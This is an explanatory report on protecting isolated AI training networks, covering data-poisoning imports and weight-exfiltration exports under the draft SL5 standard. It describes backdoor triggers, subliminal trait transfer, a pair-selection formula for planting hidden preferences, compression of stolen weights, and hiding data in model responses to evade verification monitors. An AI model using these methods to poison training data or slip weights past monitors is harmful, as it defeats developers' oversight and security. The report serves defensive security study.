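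The diode is also useful during an attack. If malware is spreading through the company's office network, the plant can cut its other connections and keep sending measurements through the diode. Engineers outside can still see what the plant is doing, which may matter for the safety of a region's power supply.

Unlike a one-way flow, a connection that the plant starts can bring data back in. The NCSC also advises plants to start all connections from inside, so that they don't leave ports open for outsiders to find. But an attacker who controls the machine at the other end can put something harmful in the reply.

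Secrecy still matters somewhat in these systems. The NCSC recommends encrypting traffic at the boundary so that attackers can't learn from it how to affect the plant. Stuxnet's makers needed design documents before they could build their attack. In cases like this, a leak comes first and makes a damaging import possible, which reverses the order in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's third threat. A plant that publishes its temperature readings should therefore still protect its controller settings.

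An outward diode does not remove the need for import checks. The plant still needs software updates, and its suppliers still visit with laptops. The NCSC gives the example of somebody connecting an infected laptop to a production network, which bypasses the diode completely.

### The NCSC's end-to-end approach

In some modern systems, a single operation involves both an import and an export. Suppose a program on the secret network requests a ship's position from the port's server. To get the position, the ministry has to send a request, which could reveal which ship it is following, and accept a reply, which could contain an exploit.

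The NCSC's May 2026 guidance on cross-domain architecture is meant to cover exchanges like this. The NCSC treats cross-domain security as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organisation's data flows, and rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate them. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC is deprecating its original design patterns for importing and exporting data, and will replace them over time. The guidance also largely replaces the NCSC's older security principles for new end-to-end designs, although the NCSC will keep using them for assurance in the medium term. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, there were 13 of these principles, and they treated attacks through content and unauthorised exports as separate problems.

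The NCSC also wants organisations outside defence and intelligence to use these methods. techUK's *Cross domain* announcement, for a briefing on 1 October 2026, mentions critical national infrastructure in particular. That may be another reason to start from data flows, because a power company and a ministry can need opposite protections for traffic in the same direction.

The change affects how people organise a design much more than it affects the asymmetry. The ministry's outgoing request still needs a check for what it reveals, and the incoming reply needs one for malicious content. A disclosure is also still harder to undo, since the ministry can't erase the port's knowledge of which ship it asked about.

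Assessing the whole exchange should still improve the risk assessment, because one team has to consider what happens if a hostile reply gets through and changes the next request. But the team can miss a combined attack if it studies each business function separately. In the infected spreadsheet example, the malware came in with the shipping data and the secrets left in photographs. The shipping data and the photographs may belong to different functions with different owners. A ministry with five ways in and four ways out has 20 such combinations, and most of them will not appear on the diagram of any single data flow.

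## What flows into an isolated AI training environment

A company that trains advanced AI models may want to isolate its most valuable systems, much as the ministry isolates its secret network. Its most important secret is the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. But training needs far more outside data than the ministry's analysts would ever bring in, and some of that data can change what the model learns to do without harming any computer.

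### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a design for such a network in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Its team includes Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights.

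The standard is a proposal rather than established practice. The March 2026 text is version 0.1, labelled a preliminary draft, and the Task Force expects to change it significantly. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, because the aim is to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. The acknowledgements list security staff from two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

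In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues consider an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend several years and up to $1 billion and use a state's infrastructure. They intend the draft mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. An attacker might want to steal or sabotage such a company's model, so the draft lists the model's inputs among the assets to protect.

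The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, although it may link several sites through encrypted lines. It contains *weight enclaves*, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including the training systems. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. Researchers can try out less thoroughly checked code elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments with few privileges.

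A training document therefore crosses two boundaries, first into the SL5 network and then into an enclave. The draft's checks on the content of outside data apply at the first crossing. Its extra rules for what enters an enclave mostly concern code, so a document that wrongly passes the first check may not be checked again.

### Damage to computers and damage to models

Each kind of import can compromise the computers that handle it, corrupt the model that the company is training, or do both.

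| Import | Possible damage to computers | Possible damage to the model | Main control in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A malformed file exploits the program that reads it | The model learns a harmful behaviour | Staging and content screening |
| Code and software packages | Hostile code runs with a researcher's rights | Altered training code changes what the model learns | Screening, then testing and signing before code enters an enclave |
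| Pretrained models | The file runs code when somebody loads it | The weights already contain a harmful behaviour | Staging, as for all external data |
| Evaluation sets | A malformed file exploits the program that reads it | Misleading tests make a bad model look safe | Staging and content screening |
| Firmware for AI chips | An implant turns off the chip's protections | Tampered chips could corrupt the training calculations | Chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed |

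The ministry's checks on incoming files mainly address the first kind of damage. Suppose an attacker publishes a web page whose text is meant to teach a model a bad habit. A virus scanner finds nothing, because the page is plain text with no macros and no parser exploit. Conversion to a simpler format keeps the words, because the company wants them. A schema for ordinary text would accept the page too. If the company buys the page as part of a large dataset, a valid signature shows that the supplier assembled these files, but not that the people who wrote them were honest.

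In Biba's terms, training on web pages is reading down. Under the low-water mark policy, a single untrustworthy page would make the model unfit for sensitive work, so in practice the company has to follow something closer to the ring policy. That approach works only if somebody knows how to validate a training document.

### Model files that run code

Developers often start from a model that someone else has trained. Many older model files use *pickle*, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can call almost any function on the computer, including those that run system commands. Loading a hostile pickle file can therefore run the attacker's program before anyone uses the model.

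A malicious model file in pickle format can undermine a software allow-list. The list may approve Python and the company's loading script but treat the model file as data, so hostile instructions in the file run inside a trusted program. Scanners can search pickle files for suspicious function calls, but attackers can evade them by finding a harmful call that the scanner doesn't flag.

A format that cannot hold instructions is safer. *Safetensors*, which the AI company Hugging Face developed, stores a short header followed by the raw numbers. The header gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory. That program could still have a bug, but the format gives an attacker far fewer opportunities.

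PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has also restricted its pickle loader. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, the loader accepts only weights and a few simple types of object by default. Users of earlier versions could turn on the same restriction, but in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw that let a hostile file run code despite it. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, so an isolated network with an older copy of PyTorch could be exposed even if its staff had turned on the restriction.

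A company that needs a model in pickle format can load it on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and import only the new file. The conversion has to preserve the weights exactly or nearly so for the model to work, so any harmful behaviour trained into them will also be in the new file. Some models also come with their own Python code, which needs the same checks as any other program.

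### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Data poisoning* means inserting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker may use it to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under this assumption they would be harder to poison.

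Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion *parameters*, another name for weights. Each standard model was trained on about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest.

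The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller models with half and double the usual amount of clean data, and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

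To measure the effect, they compared the *perplexity* of each model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from those before it, as in gibberish. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller. Within this range, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

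The researchers found a similar pattern in *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller dataset that adapts a finished model to a purpose. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests. A company that tested it without knowing the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

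Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for models far larger than 13 billion parameters, as many in use today are, or for more harmful behaviours. Earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

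A filter could also have spotted these documents fairly easily, since they contain hundreds of random tokens. An attacker trying to get past a filter would have to write something more natural, and the study doesn't show how many documents of that kind would be enough.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But the obstacle may not be large. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one typical training set. That is over a thousand times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's training data.

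An air gap doesn't prevent this attack. The company itself collects the documents and carries them into the isolated network, so the attacker never needs a connection to it.

### Subliminal learning

Anyone who opened one of the SUDO documents would see that something was wrong with it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a "student", built from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. The student often came to prefer owls as well.

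*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues found it for only a few animals with the openly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nief and colleagues found it for several more animals with that model, but did not find it at all with Llama 3.1.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One proposal is that the instruction to love owls changes the teacher's internal calculations, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The simplest way for the student to imitate those numbers may be to reproduce the same internal change, which also produces the love of owls. This would explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model.

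Converting the lists to another format would not help, because the influence is in the numbers themselves. A reader would have no reason to object to a list like "654, 823, 571".

Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the company trains the student. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they adjusted all the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a setting called the *rank*. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, so they concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

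Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The earlier comparison used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons produced the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all adjustable. But with 500,000 lists, the student with fully adjustable weights also acquired a strong preference for cats.

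This makes it hard to certify a dataset as safe, because the same lists can have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another. Feng and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing such data should consider how the company will use them. A screening team at the boundary may not know the intended use, and the researchers inside may change their methods after the data arrive.

Testing the finished model can miss the effect as well. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using standing instructions that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with only 0.9% when the instructions identified it as Qwen. They treat this sensitivity as evidence that the effect is fragile, which is reasonable if the worry is accidental transfer.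 It is less reassuring for a tester who doesn't know which instructions to use, because the instructions work much like a backdoor trigger.

Two related methods use more ordinary data. In *phantom transfer*, the teacher answers everyday questions while instructed to favour, for example, the United Kingdom. Software then removes answers that mention the country, and another AI model, which is given the target, removes any that seem even subtly favourable to it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, sometimes even when their base model differed from the teacher's. Investigators later found that these answers retained faint traces of the preference, which people and AI models could often identify by reading the data. A better filter might therefore catch some of this influence.

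The other method, *logit-linear selection*, doesn't require the attacker to write anything. It starts with an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, which developers use to teach models what people like. The attacker scores each pair by how much a secret instruction *s*, such as "You really love owls", would increase a model's own leaning towards the preferred answer:

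*w* = [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

Here *p* is the question, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The first bracket measures the leaning with the instruction, and the second measures it without. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring pairs, and a model trained on them can acquire the love of owls. Every pair might be a genuine record of someone's preference, so checking them individually might reveal nothing false or altered. The influence comes from the selection of pairs, which resembles the aggregation problem in exports.

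Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences, and Feng and colleagues say it is still unclear which more complex behaviours can transfer this way. Worse traits may also transfer, as Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which students acquired a statistically significant degree of misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. That result doesn't show that an attacker could use number lists to make a model sabotage its owner's research.

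The shared base model is also a practical obstacle for outsiders, who can't easily build a matching teacher if the company has never released its base model. The most likely source of matching data is another model the company made from the same base, and those data may never cross the outer boundary. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, but they leave specific defences against them to later versions of the standard.

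### Staging, screening and review under SL5

The draft SL5 standard builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and uses its numbering. Three of those controls set out how external data enter the network:

- **AC-4:** the company receives all external data in staging areas that are physically separate from its internal systems. Data may leave only after they pass screening, and anything that fails goes into quarantine.
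- **AC-4(15):** automated systems screen the data for adversarial content. This includes poisoned training data, *jailbreaks* (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and *adversarial examples* (inputs altered to make a model misjudge them).
- **AC-4(9):** people review quarantined data when the software has flagged them as possibly malicious, has hit an error or has given an ambiguous result.

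The screening covers text, images, audio, video, code and structured data, regardless of how the company plans to use them. Companies choose their own thresholds but should be stricter with riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs their infrastructure. The draft doesn't specify which model file formats to accept. A company could ban pickle files without years of preparation, so the choice of formats may fall outside the draft's current scope.

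Physical staging helps contain ordinary malware, but it does less against poisoned training data. If detectors miss a poisoned document today, they will still miss it after a month in quarantine unless they have improved in the meantime.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they list reliable detection among the draft's open questions. They require companies to invest in detection research, but are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. The most important control for the trained model therefore depends on technology that isn't yet adequate.

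Under the draft, companies would also treat adversarial content as malicious code, with the same arrangements for alerts, false alarms and automatic updates. Security teams are familiar with this routine, but a new poisoned document, like new malware, may not resemble anything caught before. A detector that is itself an AI model can also become a target, since it has to read the hostile text to classify it. The draft mentions inputs designed to fool AI systems that review code, and requires detectors to resist attempts to bypass them.

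Companies must record which version of the detector screened which data, so that they can scan the data again when a much better version arrives. This could help after an attack, because if the new detector finds poison in an old dataset, a company that knows which models it trained on that dataset can tell which ones to distrust. A corrupted model can be much harder to clean up than an infected laptop, since deleting the poisoned document from storage does not remove what the model learned from it, and the company may have to retrain the model at great cost.

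### Why people review only what software flags

The AC-4(9) control requires human review only of quarantined data, and it lets a company review a sample if there is too much to review in full. Requiring more would hardly be practical. A summary near the start of the draft could suggest that people read everything, because it says external data should stay in staging until both automated detection and human review are complete.

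Suppose a company wants to import 300 million documents, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them. Reviewers read 10,000 at random and recognise every poisoned document they see. The chance that they meet at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/300,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0083

That is about 0.8%. To have an even chance of coming across one, they would have to read about 830,000 documents. Reading all 300 million at one minute each would take 5 million hours, or about 2,400 people working full-time for a year. Reviewers would do worse than these figures suggest, because nobody would recognise a suspicious list of numbers by reading it.

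If the company found one poisoned document containing an odd phrase like the SUDO trigger, it could search the whole collection for that phrase and probably find the rest. A careful attacker would vary the wording around the trigger, but would still have to repeat the trigger itself, or something close to it, for the model to learn it.

Automated screening can leave few enough documents for people to review, if it raises few enough false alarms. Suppose the software catches 90% of the poisoned documents, or 225 of them. If it also flags 1% of the innocent ones, reviewers will have about 3 million false alarms, which would take 50,000 hours to check at a minute each. If it flags only 0.01%, they will have about 30,000, which would take 500 hours. In that case, fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be poisoned, and the visual search experiments suggest that people become less careful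 when targets are that rare.

With these numbers, only 25 poisoned documents would get past the software. Since 100 were too few to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an imperfect filter might stop an attacker who had prepared only 250. But an attacker who expected the filter could write 2,500 documents, of which 250 would get through. An attacker who could test drafts against a similar filter might need far fewer, because the 90% catch rate would no longer apply.

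The reviewer's job here is closer to a malware analyst's than to that of the expert who approves the ministry's briefings. Besides reading a flagged document, the reviewer needs to find out where it came from, whether similar documents came from the same source, and whether the software flagged it for a good reason. If several flagged documents trace back to one website, the company can drop the whole site without proving that every page on it is hostile, because losing one site out of millions would do the model very little harm.

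## What flows out of an isolated AI training environment

Researchers who train a model inside a weight enclave need their experiment results, and engineers need data on the machines' health. People and programs outside the enclave use the finished model's answers, and the company may eventually want to move the model itself. All of these are exports from the enclave (the high side) to the rest of the SL5 network (the low side). Anything meant for the outside world must then cross a second boundary, between the SL5 network and the outside.

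The outflows differ enormously in size, as these illustrative figures show:

| Outflow | Size | Can a person review it? | What its loss reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short results | A few kB per experiment | Yes, line by line | Which methods work, and how capable the model is |
| Logs and telemetry | Several MB a second from a large cluster | Only summaries and samples | Settings, schedules, file names and sometimes pieces of training data |
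| Model responses | A few kB each, perhaps millions a day | One at a time, but not all of them | Secrets in the model's instructions and, in bulk, enough to train an imitation |
| Weights | 2 TB for a trillion 16-bit parameters | No | The whole model |

Short results most resemble the ministry's briefings. Anyone can read "accuracy rose from 71% to 78%" in a few seconds, but only an expert can judge what a competitor could learn from it. If the table's heading includes the name of the change that produced the gain, a rival learns that the idea works and can skip months of failed experiments.

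Logs are much bulkier. Suppose 10,000 chips each report 100 measurements every second, at 4 bytes per measurement. That makes 4 MB a second, more than anyone could read. If software inside the enclave averages each measurement across all the chips and reports once a minute, only 400 bytes a minute have to leave. Engineers outside then can't identify a single faulty chip, so they have to enter the facility to examine the full logs. Error messages need more care than numeric readings such as temperatures, because a program that crashes while reading a training document may copy part of the document into the log. A company could let fixed-format numbers leave automatically and keep free text inside until someone has reviewed it.

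A single model response is easy to read, but a large collection of responses is valuable because a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called *distillation*. The SL5 draft lists outputs among the assets to protect partly for this reason. A million responses of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 GB as plain text, one five-hundredth the size of the weights in the table. The imitating model is usually much worse than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

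Nobody can review weights by reading them. A reviewer who opened the file would see a trillion small numbers, or random-looking bytes if a thief had compressed or encrypted it. The easiest thing to check about weights is how much space they take up.

### The egress limit in the SL5 draft

Control SC-7(10) of the draft standard uses that property. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that even an attacker who controls all the software inside cannot exceed the limit. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft. The draft also calls for monitoring of traffic patterns and hidden data, with the hardware limit as the backstop if monitoring fails.

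This *egress limit* depends on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they are not, the draft says the company needs other controls. The draft leaves companies to choose a speed based on the model's size and the threat they face, and it lists which thresholds would be suitable as an open question.

The idea predates the draft and appears in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). There, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a company's best model probably won't generate vastly more tokens in its lifetime than it saw in training, because otherwise the company would have done better to spend more on training. A common rule at the time was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so he expected the model's total output to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself, and thought compression might close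 the gap.

Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that such limits could fairly cheaply make it impossible to steal the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He expected them to work less well for weaker, cheaper models, which companies run for far more users.

Some companies already use egress limits. The security measures Anthropic described in May 2025 to protect model weights from non-state attackers include egress bandwidth controls and two-party authorisation. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the limit on outbound traffic was meant to prevent theft of the complete weights.

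The assumption about size is less reliable when AI systems do much of the research, which is the main case the draft considers. Thousands of AI agents could produce a great deal of text, and some of it has to leave the enclave for the experiments they run outside. The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth. A company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, delete a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, or send out only totals. It can also have the protected model write a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

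### How long a theft would take

The time needed to send a model's weights through an egress limit is

*T* = *Nb* / (*kfR*)

where

- *N* is the number of parameters;
- *b* is the number of bits per parameter;
- *k* is how many times smaller the attacker can make the weights by compressing them;
- *f* is the share of the limit that the attacker can use;
- *R* is the limit, in bits per second.

Take a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters and a limit of 1 MB (8 million bits) a second. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real facility. Uncompressed, with the whole limit available to the attacker, the theft takes

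*T* = (10¹² × 16) / (1 × 1 × 8,000,000) = 2,000,000 seconds

or about 23 days. Other values of *k* and *f* give very different answers:

| Compression (*k*) | Share of the limit (*f*) | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23 days |
| 16-fold | 100% | 1.4 days |
| 16-fold | 1% | 145 days |
| None | 1% | 6.3 years |

An attacker who used the whole limit would crowd out the results and responses people were waiting for, and somebody would probably notice within hours. Using 1% is much less conspicuous. The 145-day figure therefore assumes that other defences deter the attacker from going faster. The hardware limit has to hold even when those defences fail, so a careful company would set *f* to 100% when choosing the limit.

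Suppose the company wants a theft to take at least two years, by which time the model may be out of date. Assuming 16-fold compression, it would need to limit outgoing data to about 2 kB a second. At roughly 17 bits per token, that would allow about 950 tokens a second, enough for about 30 AI agents writing 30 tokens a second each. This limit would suit a laboratory that exports a few tables a day, but not one that relies on thousands of agents outside the enclave.

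If several enclaves hold copies of the same model, an attacker who has broken into five of them can send a different fifth of the weights from each, which divides all the times in the table by five. The company should therefore set one limit for all the copies combined.

Limiting the total amount of data that leaves the enclaves can prevent a theft, which a speed limit can only delay. If less than 125 GB leaves during the model's useful life, nobody can have sent out a 125 GB copy. However, the company would have to count every byte for years, and it could not be certain that 125 GB was the smallest useful copy.

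### Compression helps the thief

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by a factor of two to four. A thief can compress a stolen model further because it doesn't have to work immediately. The thief can repair the damage from compression afterward with some extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this approach. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. The compressed file needs only the list and the number of the entry that replaces each group. They repeated the process on the remaining errors up to four times. After rebuilding the approximate weights, they trained the model further to recover its abilities.

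Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after being compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired with further training. The original scored 56.5%. When compressed to the same size with a leading method designed for running compressed models, it scored 23.5%, about the same as guessing. The repair took a billion tokens of training, compared with 7 trillion for the original model. Random weights given the same repair training also did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

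Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. Results were worse for the larger Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter, but it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as many as the smaller model. They also suggest that an attacker could compress Llama-3-70B 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the resulting model still worked. 16-fold compression seems plausible, and the 160-fold estimate is a reason to leave a margin when setting a limit.

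The paper also estimates how much compression could help an attacker who hides weights in a public chatbot's answers. The attacker runs 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of that text for hidden data. Stealing a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters would then take 6,000 days, or about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the company has a 0.1% chance of discovering the attack each day, compression raises the chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83%. Most of these inputs are rough guesses, but compression would still give the defender fewer days to notice the attack.

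Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less regular weights to make them harder to compress, but this increased the cost of compression by only 3–10%.

### Compression also helps the defender

Legitimate outputs can also be compressed, so a company may be able to do the same work under a tighter limit. Greenblatt proposed putting copies of a weak model, whose theft would do little harm, on both sides of the boundary. The copy inside predicts each token of the strong model's answer, and the enclave sends out only the corrections. The copy outside makes the same predictions and uses the corrections to rebuild the answer.

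*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such methods can compress chatbot answers. Small models adapted to particular subjects compressed the answers to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. On competition mathematics problems, first asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible brought the compressed size down to 3–4% of the original.

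In an experiment based on the game Twenty Questions, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The stronger Claude Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its work. Opus could run its own copy of Haiku to generate the questions, so only Opus's ten one-bit answers had to cross the boundary. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku then got 23–72% right on the easier tests and 7–38% on the harder ones.

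Those percentages overstate what ten bits can carry. In several tests, Haiku corrected almost as many problems when it answered its own questions as when Opus answered them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19% by itself and 23% with Opus's help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%. Opus was also given the correct answer before it replied, which wouldn't happen in real use. The ordinary compression results are a better guide to what a company could rely on.

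If a typical answer has 700 tokens, or about 12,000 bits, a limit of 2 kB a second would let through roughly one answer a second uncompressed, 13 with tenfold compression, and about 40 if the strong model also shortened them as much as it did the mathematics answers. The defender's gain is therefore about as large as the thief's 16-fold gain from compressing weights. If both sides compress as well as they can, the ratio of the model's size to the size of its outputs stays roughly the same.

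Exact compression requires the two copies of the weak model to make identical predictions. Tiny rounding differences between machines can make the copies diverge and garble everything after that point.

### Checking responses for hidden data

Another way to slow a thief is to reduce *f*, the share of the outflow that can carry stolen data. An attacker who controls the server that runs a model can hide weights in the model's responses by choosing between equally plausible words, so a reader would see nothing wrong.

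A second, trusted computer can detect some of these choices. A model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a *seed*. If the company records the seed, it can rerun the request and should get almost exactly the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the trusted computer reruns a random selection of responses and flags tokens that would have been very unlikely with the recorded seed. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper estimates that an attacker trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the output, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower.

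The estimate assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the trusted computer, predict which responses it will check, or send information another way, such as through the timing of replies. Deciding when to raise an alarm is also hard, because honest servers don't reproduce their responses perfectly. Computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In tests on four models, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatched token in 41–87% of honest responses.

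The 2025 method left companies to decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treated a single token in its most serious category as an alarm, the method flagged nearly every honest series of 250 responses. Their method adds up evidence over many responses, giving more weight to mismatches where the original choice was not close. They designed it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the model, machines and mix of requests stay the same. It typically caught an attacker who did not know the seed within 6 to 14 responses.

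An attacker who knew the seed could do better by changing tokens only where the choice was very close. On one model, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token for 250 responses without setting off the alarm. At that rate, sending a 125 GB compressed model would take about 33 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or a few dozen responses.

### Secrets that fit under any limit

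A *training recipe* describes how to build a model: its structure, the data mixture, the order of the training stages and the settings that worked. A useful one could fit in 10 kB, about four pages of text. It would leave the enclave in 0.01 seconds at 1 MB a second, in five seconds at 2 kB a second, and in 22 hours even through a covert channel of one bit a second. Any rate limit low enough to protect the recipe would also stop the results that the enclave exists to produce.

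The training recipe may be worth nearly as much as the model weights to a rival with enough chips to use it. The SL5 draft lists AI research and software as critical assets, but control SC-7(10) specifically protects models. To protect small secrets such as the recipe, someone has to review the content of what leaves the environment.

For short results, a company can adapt the procedure that governments use for briefings. A researcher asks to export a table, a colleague who knows the work checks what it reveals, and a release authority decides whether the recipient should have it. The colleague should check the headings, file names and footnotes as well as the numbers, because a name that lists a run's settings reveals more than "Run 14". Aggregation is a risk too, because a series of individually harmless results can show which line of research the company is pursuing.

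People can't review every response that AI agents send out of an enclave. It would make more sense to let those responses go to the rest of the SL5 network under the egress limit and automated checks, and to save human review for the much smaller amount of material that leaves that network. This exposes the recipe to more people and programs, so the wider network also needs to be well protected. It also can't stop researchers from carrying the recipe out in their heads.

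An egress limit also does not stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt pointed out that someone who had broken in could run the model for their own purposes and take out only the answers.

### Moving weights on purpose

Sometimes the company has a good reason to export weights. It may need a copy at a second facility, want to serve the model from an ordinary data centre, or decide to publish it. An egress limit would make such a transfer take weeks, so the company needs an authorised way to bypass the limit, which a thief will also try to use.

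In the SL5 draft, that route is encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't allow a direct network connection between weight enclaves at different facilities, so staff must carry anything that exceeds the limit. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The sites would normally exchange updates that contain a number for every parameter, so each exchange could be as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying these updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative.

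Control AC-3(2) requires *dual authorisation* for operations on protected weights, meaning that two authorised people must approve them. One must be a custodian with the draft's highest clearance. The draft calls for technical enforcement of the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person has all of it. This matters because a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, and anyone who could fill one and walk out would bypass the network limit.

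Encryption makes a lost drive much less serious, but the company then has to protect the key, which is far too small for an egress limit to stop it from leaking. The key should travel separately from the drive, and the equipment at each end should store it in hardware that prevents other software from reading it.

Before a model leaves, a release authority must approve its transfer to the destination. Reading the file can't inform that decision, so the authority must rely on other evidence, such as tests of the model's abilities, a record of how the company trained it, and the security of the destination. Staff can then check that the file has the expected size and format, and that its hash matches that of the model the authority approved.

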